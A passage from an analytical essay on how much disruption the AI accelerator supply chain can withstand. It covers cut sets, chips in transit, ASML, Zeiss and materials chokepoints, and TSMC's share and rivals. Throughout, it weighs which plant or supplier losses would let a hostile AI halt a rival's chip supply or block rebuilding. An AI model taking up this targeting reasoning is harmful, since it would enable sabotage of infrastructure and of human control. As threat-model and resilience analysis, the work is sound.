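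The capacities in the rule include only what is available to AI. Slack is capacity at a stage that could make accelerators but is now idle or used for other products. It varies widely between stages. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. The remainder is not all slack, because it also includes purchases by AI chip designers that Epoch AI does not track, stock held by partners, and errors in the estimates, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

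Reliability engineers use the term "cut set" for any combination of component failures that makes a whole system fail. ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, defines a cut set as minimal if removing any one failure leaves a combination that no longer makes the system fail. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) teaches engineers to use cut sets to find vulnerabilities in a modelled system.

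For chips, a cut set is a group of facilities whose joint loss would stop production. It is minimal if some production could continue with any one of those facilities still running. If a stage has five plants, all five together are a minimal cut set, but they are not the smallest one if another stage has only two plants. The relevant number is the size of the smallest cut set in the whole chain.

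### A chain with ten plants

An invented industry has five logic plants, three memory plants and two packaging plants, and any plant can work with any other. Each logic plant can make processors for 60,000 accelerators a month, or 300,000 in total. Each memory plant can supply 40,000 accelerators and each packaging plant can package 60,000, so both of those stages can handle 120,000. The industry therefore ships 120,000 accelerators a month, and the remaining logic capacity goes to phones and laptops.

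The next table shows how many accelerators the industry could ship each month after losing plants at a single stage, if phone and laptop makers gave up capacity whenever AI needed it.

| Plants lost at one stage | Logic | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 60,000 | – | – |
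| 5 | 0 | – | – |

At least two plants would have to be lost to stop production, and losing both packaging plants would do it. The logic stage has more capacity than accelerators need, so it could lose three of its five plants before accelerator output fell, though phone makers would be hurt much sooner. In practice, using that extra capacity would take longer than the table assumes.

Production losses at different stages cannot be added together, so the effect of closing several plants depends on which stages they belong to. If one packaging plant closes, the industry can ship 60,000 accelerators a month. If a memory plant then closes, the remaining memory supply can still support 80,000, so output stays at 60,000. Together, these closures halve output, whereas closing two packaging plants would stop it entirely.

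#### Spreading out one stage

Now suppose the packaging company replaces its two plants with four, each half the size. Total capacity is the same, but stopping production at this stage now takes four losses instead of two. The smallest cut set for the whole industry rises only from two to three, because losing all three memory plants would also stop production.

If the memory makers then split their production over six plants, packaging becomes the weakest stage again, with four plants. If packaging also spread over six, logic would be the weakest, with five. When any plant can work with any other, the smallest cut set has as many plants as the stage with the fewest, so it reaches six only if every stage has at least six plants. Public money spent on spreading out one stage therefore soon stops helping unless the other stages spread out too.

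The number of losses that would stop production also depends on who owns the plants. This example keeps the earlier assumptions that one company does all the packaging, in two countries, and that three companies make memory in a single country. It also assumes that two companies make the logic, in three countries.

| What stops as a unit | Smallest number of losses with two packaging plants | With four packaging plants |
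|---|---|---|
| A site | 2 (packaging) | 3 (memory) |
| A firm | 1 (the packaging company) | 1 (the packaging company) |
| A country | 1 (the one with the memory plants) | 1 (the one with the memory plants) |

Spreading packaging across several sites helps if a site is lost, but not if the packaging company goes bankrupt or the country with the memory plants bans exports. The number of losses that would stop production could therefore be one or three, depending on whether a loss means a site, a company or a country.

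#### Near-complete loss, and losses by chance

The number of losses needed for a complete halt depends heavily on very small plants. If a third plant that could package only 1,000 accelerators a month joined the two large packaging plants, all three would have to close before output reached zero, and the smallest cut set would grow from two to three. But losing the two large plants would still remove more than 99 percent of output, and a rival that needed 100,000 accelerators would wait more than eight years for the small plant to package them. The forum reader's question about 90 or 99 percent is better in one way than a question about a complete halt, because a tiny plant cannot change the answer so much.

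*Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains* (2023) defines resilience as the highest rate of supplier failure that a network can withstand while keeping almost all production going. The invented industry does badly by that standard, since losing any one memory plant removes a third of its output. It does better when measured by how many losses would bring output to zero.

The chance of a halt also depends on whether the plants are lost by accident or chosen deliberately. Ten plants make 45 possible pairs, and losing only one of those pairs, the two packaging plants, would halt output. If accidents closed two plants at random, the chance of a halt would be about 2 percent. If they closed three, the chance would be 7.5 percent, because 8 of the 120 possible groups contain both packaging plants and one consists of the three memory plants. Someone who could choose which two plants to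 close could always halt output by choosing the packaging plants. An industry's record of surviving accidents is therefore only limited evidence about whether it would survive a deliberate attack.

The same arithmetic holds only if plants fail independently. An earthquake, a power failure or a shortage of one chemical can close several at once, and this is more likely when the plants are in the same country. *Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains* allows for links between failures that come from outside the supply network. A count of sites leaves these links out, so it can make an industry look safer than it is.

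The example also leaves out the companies that supply the plants. If all five logic plants bought a certain machine from one maker and that maker were lost, the plants could at first keep running the machines they had, but they could not easily add more. This would be a growth halt, and it might later become an output halt if the plants needed parts or repairs that only the lost maker could provide.

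### Chips already on their way

Shipments would not stop on the day a plant closed. According to Epoch AI, fabs make the processors about 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. Memory has to be ready when packaging begins, so memory makers must also finish at least 8 weeks before shipment.

Epoch AI's figures for logic differ between pages. It uses 10 weeks in its fuller account, counted from the completion of the wafer, with a range of 8 to 14, and gives 12 weeks in its FAQ. These are modelling assumptions, and actual times vary between chips and designers. For packaging, the figure is 8 weeks on each page, with a range of 6 to 10.

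If no more finished wafers left the logic plants, accelerators could keep shipping for roughly 10 to 16 weeks. Wafers still inside the fabs could extend this if the fabs were able to finish them, since a wafer can spend up to four months there. If packaging stopped, shipments could last about 8 weeks, provided the packages already in the plants survived and someone could complete them. Otherwise shipments would end sooner, because Epoch's 8 weeks include the time in packaging as well as final assembly and testing.

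Work in progress delays a gap in shipments but doesn't shorten it. If packaging stopped for four weeks and then resumed at its old rate, customers would keep receiving new accelerators for about two months and then receive none for four weeks. To fill the gap, the industry would need finished stock or spare packaging capacity. Processors made during the stoppage would go into storage, and the packaging plants could clear that backlog only by running faster than before.

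Epoch AI reports that Nvidia held inventory worth $21.4 billion at cost in January 2026: $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of unfinished work and $3.8 billion of materials. Epoch attributes 70 to 80 percent of the total to GPUs. If the same share applies to finished goods, Nvidia had $6.2 billion to $7 billion of finished GPUs. The four main designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, or $1 billion a week. By this rough comparison, Nvidia's finished GPUs equaled six or seven weeks of the four designers' average output, and less at the faster rate they had reached by the end of the year.

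Not all of that stock would help someone who wanted the newest chips. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell in China once exports were approved. Epoch also assumes that about 70 percent of Nvidia's unfinished units had already reached packaging, and that the other 30 percent were processors that still needed both memory and packaging. Those processors could not be finished if the packaging plants closed.

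The delay is a disadvantage for an AI trying to stop a rival. Governments would learn of the plant closures well before anyone ran short of accelerators, and they could use those weeks to protect the remaining plants and decide who should get the chips still to come.

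## Lithography machines and materials: sole suppliers upstream of the fabs

If a packaging plant closed, the accelerators already in production would give governments several weeks to react. They could have much longer after the loss of a company further upstream, depending on what the company sells. A fab runs a lithography machine for years, so if the machine's maker disappeared, the fab could keep making chips with the machines it already had. But it uses up wafers and chemicals every day, and if it could no longer buy them, it would have to stop when its stock ran out.

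Frontier AI depends on ASML less directly than the common claim suggests. ASML supplies lithography machines to the fabs, and if it stopped, the fabs could still make chips for a time with the machines they already have.

### What an EUV machine does

Inside an EUV machine, mirrors gather the light from the tin plasma and direct it onto a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The light bounces off the mask, and more mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. The machine uses mirrors because glass lenses would absorb EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light must travel through a vacuum. After each exposure, the machine moves the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again.

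ASML's current standard EUV machine handles 220 wafers an hour, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. Running nonstop, one machine would process wafers about 1.9 million times a year. Each wafer goes through once for each layer that needs EUV, so if a chip had ten such layers, one machine could serve about 190,000 wafers a year. The real figure is lower because machines stop for maintenance.

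### Why only ASML sells one

ASML's main competitors in lithography, Canon and Nikon, compete only with its older DUV machines. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from about 2021, puts Nikon's share of the market for immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, at 9 percent, with ASML holding the rest. A fab without EUV machines would therefore still depend mostly on ASML.

Anyone trying to build a rival EUV machine, as China is, has to find or create suppliers as well as match the billions of euros and 17 years that ASML spent on EUV. About 80 percent of what goes into ASML's machines comes from suppliers. Many EUV parts have a single supplier because they are so specialised that paying a second firm to make them rarely makes economic sense. The necessary engineers are also scarce, and ASML says it usually cannot hire them from other industries.

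The most important supplier is Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of the German optics company Zeiss. It is the only source of ASML's mirrors, lenses and other critical optics, and its output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML tells investors that if Zeiss could not produce optics for a prolonged period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Companies list remote dangers in investor disclosures partly for legal reasons, so the warning doesn't mean a stoppage is likely. Counting by firm, the supply of new EUV machines has at least two cut sets of size one, ASML and Zeiss.

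### How many machines there are

ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of the same annual report, lists sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives EUV revenue of €11.6 billion for 2025, which works out to about €242 million per machine. The average was almost the same in the third quarter of 2026, at €241 million, based on the 17 machines and €4.1 billion reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Both figures are averages across models, so neither is the list price of any one machine.

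Sales for those two years and that one quarter total 109 machines. The number installed must be well above that, since ASML introduced its standard EUV line in 2013 and its machines tend to stay in use. The total may also omit a few machines already in fabs, because ASML ships some before final testing and records the sale only when the customer accepts them.

### If deliveries stopped

If ASML stopped delivering machines tomorrow, the installed ones would keep printing chips, leaving aside reports that someone could disable them remotely. The first effect would be lost growth in chip output, and even that would take time to appear. heise online's *Lithography systems* notes that more than a year passes between a machine's delivery and the arrival in shops of chips from a new production line, so machines delivered this year would still be adding to output next year.

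After that, the lost growth would be large. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. If EUV deliveries grew at that rate from 17 a quarter, ASML would deliver about 88 machines in 2027 and 115 in 2028. A stoppage lasting both years would therefore deprive the industry of about 200 machines, more than twice as many as ASML sold in 2024 and 2025 together. Chipmakers would miss these machines, since Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in both years and that some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

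Fabs would also lose upgrades. ASML's current standard model prints 37 percent more wafers an hour than its predecessor, and the company has been upgrading older machines in customers' fabs to the same specification. Upgrading 100 older machines adds as much capacity as buying 37 more of them.

Accelerator output could still grow for a while without any new machines, even if the chip industry as a whole could not. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used only about 12 percent of advanced logic in 2025. Doubling that share would allow them twice as many processors of the same size and leave fewer chips for phones and laptops. Memory and packaging would have to keep up, though, and they have much less slack.

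### How long the installed machines would last

Lithography machines can last for decades. ASML says that about 95 percent of the machines it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, still work, and ASML plans to keep them running until at least 2035.

But ASML has had to work hard to keep these machines running. Suppliers stopped supporting old parts, electronics became obsolete, and experienced engineers retired. ASML responded by redesigning critical components and reverse-engineering others. Because the machines had their maker's support, their record is not much help in judging how long a machine would last without it. The PAS 5500 is also far simpler than any EUV machine.

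We can't tell from ASML's service income how many machines would stop without its help, because the reported figures combine repairs, which keep a machine running, with upgrades, which make it faster. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales. ASML (2026) reported €2.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives €3.3 billion for the third. Tom's Hardware attributes much of that unexpectedly high third-quarter figure to upgrades.

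Fabs would have some ways to maintain their machines without ASML. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of their own servicing or find other companies to do it. ASML now repairs more parts close to its customers than it used to, and reuses 90 percent of the parts returned from fabs and its own factories. A local repair centre might be able to keep working for some time if its staff were willing, but it would still run short of any part that only Zeiss or another sole supplier can make.

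How quickly fabs lose EUV machines would depend heavily on whether engineers can repair them. Suppose, for illustration, that fabs have 100 EUV machines and no spare parts left, and that each month 5 percent of the working machines need a part that nobody makes any more. Without repairs, fabs would permanently lose 5 percent of their working machines each month. If engineers could strip one of every five broken machines to repair the other four, the monthly loss would fall to 1 percent.

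| Months after spares run out | Machines working without swaps | Machines working with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 74 | 94 |
| 12 | 54 | 89 |
| 24 | 29 | 79 |

Swapping parts works only if different parts fail in different machines. If the same part wears out in all of them, a stripped machine has no working copy of it, and the decline looks more like the middle column. A stock of spares would delay the decline in both cases.

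In discussing its supply and service risks, ASML gives no failure rate, no figure for spares held by fabs, and no estimate of how long an EUV machine could run without support. What it has published is consistent with chip output staying flat for years or starting to fall within months.

Even the bad case might leave enough machines for AI processors, if those processors got priority through government action or prices and the remaining machines were in suitable fabs. With 29 of every 100 machines working, fabs would have more than twice the 12 percent of capacity that the largest designers used in 2025. The comparison is rough because AI and phone processors do not need exactly the same machine time. Memory is harder to judge because it also needs EUV machines.

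### Materials that fabs use up

A fab that loses a chemical it needs for every wafer will stop as soon as its stock runs out. The main materials fabs consume are silicon wafers, photoresist, and the gases used to deposit and etch films. Packaging also requires an insulating film for the substrate under the chips. Japan is the leading supplier of photoresist and substrate film, while the gases come from a wider range of countries. Akimitsu reports that five firms have 90 percent of the wafer market.

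A high market share alone doesn't make any of these a chokepoint. How long production can continue also depends on stocks and on other suppliers:

Days at full output = days of stock / share of supply lost

A fab with 60 days' stock of a material can run for 60 days after losing its whole supply. If a second source keeps delivering half, the stock lasts 120 days, and after that the fab can run at half speed. If the five wafer firms that together hold 90 percent of the market had equal shares, each would have 18 percent. With 60 days of stock, the industry could then run at full output for about 333 days after losing one of them, long enough for the others to respond.

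That result assumes that every fab can use every supplier's wafers, which is too optimistic. Before a fab changes a material, its engineers have to requalify the process by checking that the new material works as well as the old one. A slightly different photoresist might print lines that are a little too wide and ruin the chips. Engineers can test single steps quickly, but a test on finished chips takes at least as long as making them from a wafer, which ASML says can take up to six months.

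Suppose a fab with 60 days of photoresist in stock loses its only supplier and needs 180 days to qualify another. It will produce nothing for 120 days. If it had qualified a second supplier in advance, it would lose no production as long as that supplier could deliver enough within 60 days. The suppliers' market shares could be the same in both cases. Companies seldom publish their stock levels or say which suppliers they have qualified, so outsiders usually can't tell which case applies.

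How hard the product is to make also matters. Lin reports that Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around a fab, but the technology is relatively simple and five other countries make them. Those countries could probably expand production if Japan stopped. A large share of the market for a simple product may only mean that others have had little reason to compete.

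Gallium might matter less to AI hardware than the concentration of its supply suggests. Akimitsu puts China's share of primary production at about 99 percent. China began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. But accelerator processors are made of silicon. Gallium goes mainly into other kinds of chip, such as those for radio signals and power supplies, so a shortage would affect AI hardware less directly. Gallium is also not rare. It is a by-product of aluminium ores, and Akimitsu argues that China dominates production because it built the processing plants, which other countries could also do, given time.

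Some materials are needed to build the machines themselves, including the rare earth elements in their magnets. China restricted exports of certain rare earths in 2025, then suspended the restrictions until November 2026. ASML had been preparing since early 2024, mainly because of the magnets, and says it has seen no significant impact on customers. If the magnets had run out, ASML would have struggled to build new machines and perhaps some spare parts, but the machines already in fabs would have kept their magnets.

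Masks fall between machines and materials. A fab uses the same mask many times, but every new chip design needs its own set. Lin puts Japan's share of the market for advanced masks at 53 percent, the United States' at 40 percent and Taiwan's at 7 percent. If all three stopped making masks, fabs could keep producing existing designs until their masks wore out, but Nvidia could not bring out a new generation of chips.

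| Input | Concentration | First effect of losing the whole supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Fabs cannot add EUV capacity |
| Resist-coating machines | Two Japanese firms, 96% | Fabs cannot add coating capacity |
| Advanced masks | Japan 53%, United States 40% | New designs stop |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% | Output stops when stocks run out |
| Gallium | China, 99% | Other kinds of chip run short first |

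### Does frontier AI depend on ASML alone?

The claim is mostly right about expansion, because a chipmaker that wants more leading-edge capacity has to buy more EUV machines from ASML. But "alone" is too strong even here, since Zeiss and some lesser-known equipment makers could also stop that expansion. By Lin's figures, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make nearly all the machines that coat wafers with resist for both EUV and DUV. Two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, make all the electrochemical coating tools, which deposit films on wafers.

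If ASML disappeared, Nvidia's next delivery of current accelerators would still arrive, as would many after it. Losing all photoresist or all wafers would stop the fabs much sooner, even though no single firm supplies all the world's wafers.

Removing ASML would therefore be a poor way for a hostile AI to quickly cut off a rival's supply of chips. Growth would not slow for more than a year, and governments would spend that time rebuilding the company from whatever remained of its 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. An AI that could wait might care more about limiting how much computing power people had ten years later, but it would have to keep ASML from recovering for most of that period.

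## Leading-edge fabs: TSMC's share, its rivals and the spread beyond Taiwan

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced chipmaking. If TSMC stopped production, most of the world's supply of leading-edge processors would end once the chips in progress had shipped. A halt in ASML's machine deliveries would have a less immediate effect, because fabs could keep making processors with the machines they already have.

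Epoch assumed that share when it estimated how many wafers the world makes at 3 to 5 nm, the processes behind current accelerators. It divided TSMC's revenue from those processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up the result as if TSMC made 90 percent of the total. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the twelve months of production that fed accelerator shipments in 2025. Scher and colleagues also give about 90 percent, as does a paper from the American think tank CNAS, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). The three agree closely, but they may all rely on the same few market estimates.

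Several other figures look similar but count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | TSMC's share of the most advanced chipmaking | 2025 |
| 92% | Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic | 2021 source |
| 72.5% | TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking | Second quarter of 2026 |
| 74% | Share of TSMC's own wafer revenue from 7 nm and below | 2025 |

The 92 percent figure is the most dated. Akimitsu takes it from a 2021 publication, and TSMC now also makes leading-edge chips in the United States. The 72.5 percent comes from 조 (2026), in *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다*, which gives Samsung 5.9 percent on the same measure. That measure covers old processes as well as new ones, so it is of little use for judging accelerators. The 74 percent in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes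 the makeup of TSMC's sales, not its share of world supply.

### Two or three plants, or nearly twenty

Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. If so, closing those plants would have stopped most production of AI chips at the time, but not all of it, because Epoch AI lists AMD's MI350 and the seventh generation of Google's in-house accelerator, the TPU, as 3 nm chips.

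The estimate was out of date within a year. In 2026 nearly every major accelerator family is moving to N3, TSMC's 3 nm process, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), which reports on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Jacobs's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* reports that TSMC also began volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. Scher and colleagues give no plant count for either of these newer processes. The 5 nm lines still exist and could go on making the previous generation of accelerators from existing designs. Stopping all production would therefore mean closing plants at several nodes.

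*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chip production much higher, at fewer than 20. Both numbers could be right, because Scher and colleagues were counting the plants behind one process at one company, while the larger number is for inspectors, who would presumably want to watch every fab that might make an AI chip, even if that meant watching a few too many. The larger number is closer to the one that matters for the argument about a hostile AI, because stopping all production would mean stopping every fab that could make accelerators. Adding just one plant each for Samsung and Intel takes the count past three.

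Sources also differ on what counts as one plant. TSMC is building several fabs next to each other in Arizona, and some reports call the newest a second fab while others call it the second phase of the first. A count of "two or three plants" could therefore mean two or three buildings, or two or three large sites with several buildings each.

### How much logic capacity AI could take from other products

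AI has used only a small share of leading-edge wafers, which is the strongest reason to doubt that losing a few plants would stop the supply of AI processors. The four big American designers took about 12 percent of 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, or roughly 380,000 to 420,000 wafers based on Epoch AI's total. Nearly all the rest went into phones, personal computers, networking equipment and other products. If every remaining line could make accelerators, and accelerators got priority, the world could have lost 88 percent of this capacity before AI output had to fall.

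Without TSMC, other firms could in theory have met about 83 percent (10/12) of AI's needs in 2025, because they make about 10 percent of the wafers and AI needed 12 percent.

The 83 percent estimate is imprecise because it is very sensitive to TSMC's assumed share, which is a rounded number. Epoch estimates TSMC's wafers from its revenue, so a different share would change the estimated output of everyone else. If the share were five points higher, at 95 percent, the other firms could have met only about 39 percent of AI's needs, less than half the original estimate. If it were five points lower, at 85 percent, they could have met 132 percent.

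Little of this capacity is idle. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at around 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 but have been near or above 100 percent since late that year, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. TSMC and the memory makers spent less on new plants and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because they feared that demand would disappear after they had built for it. Chipmakers do not keep spare fabs as insurance, so AI chips can get extra wafers only if another customer gives some up.

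In 2024 and 2025, AI designers could get more wafers by outbidding those customers, according to Epoch AI. Outbidding has limits even in normal times, because many customers have long contracts and TSMC reserves some capacity for reliable buyers such as Apple, even if they pay less. In an emergency, a government could presumably override these arrangements.

#### The slack is shrinking

SemiAnalysis expects AI to use just under 60 percent of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, The Decoder reports. On those numbers, TSMC could lose about 40 percent of its N3 output in 2026 before the supply for AI ran short, but only 14 percent in 2027.

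The 12 percent and 60 percent figures for AI's share of leading-edge logic, a year apart, aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of 3 to 5 nm wafers from every maker, while the second is a share of TSMC's N3 process alone, which AI designers are all moving to. If N3 made up a third of all 3 to 5 nm wafers, 60 percent of N3 would be 20 percent of the total. SemiAnalysis may also count more kinds of chip as AI than Epoch, which tracks four designers' accelerators.

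Still, the newest accelerators need N3, TSMC's 3 nm process, so spare capacity on older lines can't make them. Extra N3 wafers would have to come mainly from phone chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs, if there were enough memory for them. By 2027 phone makers will have far fewer N3 wafers left to divert. If a disaster then closed part of TSMC's N3 capacity, Nvidia would have to accept fewer Rubin chips or go back to making older ones.

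Going back to older chips might be reasonable. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations use TSMC's 4 nm processes, which belong to its 5 nm family. Customers would get less computing power from each chip, but they would not have to wait for a redesign because the designs and masks already exist.

### Why a rival's fab cannot simply take over

Engineers design an accelerator for one foundry, using its library of circuit blocks and its process design kit, files that describe what the foundry can print and how its transistors behave. Samsung's transistors and wires differ from TSMC's, so a layout that works at TSMC may break Samsung's spacing rules, or some of its signals may arrive too late. To move the design, engineers have to redo the layout, check it, order new masks, and test chips from the new fab.

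The 83 percent is therefore an upper bound. Reaching it would have required the other firms' fabs to move every design to their own processes, replace all their existing work and match TSMC's results. Epoch AI lists only TSMC processes for the current accelerators of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, so if TSMC had stopped in 2025, those fabs could have made almost none of these accelerators at first, however many wafers they had.

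A company that wants two manufacturers for a chip has to prepare the design for both in advance. Tesla is using both TSMC and Samsung for its in-house AI chips, according to CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026). Samsung had completed its version of AI5, a Tesla chip for self-driving systems, by July 2026, according to Nam's *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (2026). The chip had reached tape-out, the point where designers hand the finished layout to the fab.

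Tesla's chip also gives a rough idea of how long the move takes. Samsung planned trial runs for around the start of October 2026 and expected to finish checking its processes by the end of the year, with volume production in 2027. So at least half a year separates the finished layout from volume production, on top of the months or years engineers spent on the layout. Samsung was also opening a new fab, which may have slowed the move, but a data-centre accelerator is probably harder to move than a car chip.

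Moving a design between two fabs of the same company should be much easier than moving it to another company, since both fabs can use the same process and the same kit. TSMC already shifts some steps of N3 production to its other fabs to make more wafers. If one TSMC fab closed, moving to another would probably delay Nvidia by fewer months than starting again with Samsung.

### What the fabs outside Taiwan make now

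The table lists what each firm makes as of late 2026 separately from what it still plans to make, because announcements about new fabs can make leading-edge chipmaking seem more widespread than it is.

| Firm | What it makes now | What it plans |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | 4 nm chips at its first fab | 3 nm chips in volume from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung | 4 nm chips on a full line, and some 2 nm chips | 2 nm chips in volume in the United States from 2027 |
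| Intel | Mainly its own processors | Chips for its first outside customer on its newest process |
| Rapidus (Japan) | Test structures | Standard 2 nm chips by March 2028, AI versions later |

#### TSMC in Arizona

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab is profitable and increasing production. The fab may matter more in an emergency than its size suggests, because it makes 4 nm chips. Accelerators that already use TSMC's 4 nm processes should therefore need little or no redesign to be made there. They would still need advanced packaging, for which there are fewer options.

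TSMC's other Arizona fabs are not yet producing chips. In April 2026 TSMC said that the building for the second fab was complete and that it planned to start moving equipment in during the last quarter of the year (ABC15, *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline*). The target for volume production there was the third quarter of 2027, according to a December 2026 EconoTimes article, *Qualcomm Plans New Snapdragon Chip Production at TSMC's Arizona Fabs*. The third fab should get its equipment from September 2027. TSMC has also promised at least four more chip plants, which brings its total American commitment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

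Even if TSMC's expansion abroad goes to plan, most of its capacity will stay in Taiwan for years. According to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper, about 20 percent of capacity would be outside Taiwan by 2028, and about 30 percent of capacity at 2 nm and below would be in the United States by 2030. Production in Arizona already makes it less likely that cutting off one country would stop all production, but it could currently replace only a small part of Taiwan's output.

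#### Samsung

Samsung is the only company besides TSMC that already makes leading-edge chips for outside customers in volume. CNews reports that Samsung's 4 nm line has been full since late 2025, and the company has raised some prices by 10 to 15 percent. To take on Nvidia's work, Samsung would therefore have to make fewer chips for other customers.

Samsung plans for its new American fab to make up to 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year, about one and a half times what the four AI designers used in 2025. But Tesla, Broadcom and Arm have already reserved most or all of the early capacity. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, also treats good yields and stable output there as still unproven.

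The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. 조 cites a report that the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process was approaching 60 percent in September 2026, while CNews mentions newer figures of about 80 percent. The difference matters a great deal for large chips. In the simplest model, faults land at random and any fault ruins the chip. A chip four times as large then works only if four areas of the smaller size are all free of faults:

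Yield of the large chip = (yield of the small chip)⁴

A 60 percent yield on the small chip becomes about 13 percent on the large one, and 80 percent becomes about 41 percent. Neither report gives the chip size for its yield figure. Accelerator designers also add spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so some chips with defects can still be used. Even so, a process that is good enough for phone chips may produce mostly unusable accelerators, which is another reason not to count Samsung's wafers as equal to TSMC's.

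#### Intel and Rapidus

Intel has leading-edge fabs but very little experience of making other companies' chips in them. Intel (2026) reported third-quarter foundry revenue of $6.7 billion and company-wide sales between its own divisions of $6.3 billion, so nearly all of the foundry's work seems to have been for Intel.

In November 2026 Intel announced the first outside customer for its 18A family of processes, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. The customer, which Intel has not named, chose 18A-P, a version that entered risk production (early manufacture before a process is fully proven) in June. Intel says it can't meet demand for its own products. Its fabs could probably make accelerators eventually, but for now they have no large accelerator from Nvidia or Google ready to manufacture.

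Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government money, can't make up for any loss yet. It showed working 2 nm transistors in July 2025, but a processor needs far more than that. According to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026), the company missed its summer 2026 target for SRAM, the memory cells inside a processor. SRAM repeats the same small circuit many millions of times, so it quickly exposes faults that tests on single transistors miss.

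Rapidus, which has not begun commercial production, now plans to start in stages. Standard chips should enter production between October 2027 and March 2028, and a high-performance version for AI in April 2028 or later, according to UDN's *Rapidus出師不利？*. UA.News' *Rapidus delays some advanced chip production until 2029* reports that the company blames the change on increasingly complex requirements from potential customers.

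### How long a new fab takes

If existing fabs can't make up for a loss, someone has to build new ones. CNAS says building a fab takes two to four years, and sometimes longer.

| Way to replace lost output | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Move a design to another firm's fab | New layout, new masks and tests | At least half a year after the layout is ready, going by Tesla's chip |
| An experienced firm builds a fab | Building, equipment and trial production | Two to four years, sometimes longer |
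| A new firm enters the market | All of that, plus developing a process | More than five years, going by Rapidus |

Some reports give shorter times because they cover less of the work. According to Hartware, TSMC has cut the time to set up a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, after construction of the first Arizona fab took up to three years. But TSMC's second Arizona building was complete by April 2026, and if volume production starts there in the third quarter of 2027, it will have taken at least 15 months to go from a finished building to a working fab.

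TSMC's improvement shows how much a firm's experience matters. The estimates of two to four years assume that an experienced firm still exists, with its engineers and process records. If TSMC lost its plants but kept its people, it could rebuild in the United States or elsewhere using processes that already work. If it lost its people too, the world would rely more on Samsung and Intel, or on newcomers like Rapidus. Even with about $15 billion in government support and no emergency, Rapidus will have taken more than five years to produce its first commercial chips if it meets its current schedule.

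Nobody knows whether an emergency would speed up construction. Governments could waive permits and pay for work around the clock. But if several large fabs closed together, every chipmaker would want new EUV machines at once, and ASML delivered only 17 in the third quarter of 2026. Shortages of machines and experienced engineers could easily cancel out the benefit of the extra money.

Anyone building replacement fabs would also be unable to hide them from whoever had closed the first plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how to enforce treaties on AI, concludes that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to hide, and that this will probably remain so for some years. This helps treaty inspectors, but it would equally help a hostile AI that wanted to prevent rebuilding.

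The premise that nothing could replace the lost sites in time is therefore fairly strong for logic chips if all of TSMC's leading-edge fabs were gone. Other firms would need many months to offer any real substitute and several years to offer a full one. The premise is much weaker if only some of the fabs were gone, because the remaining ones could switch from phone chips to accelerators whose designs already fit them.

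### China's separate chain

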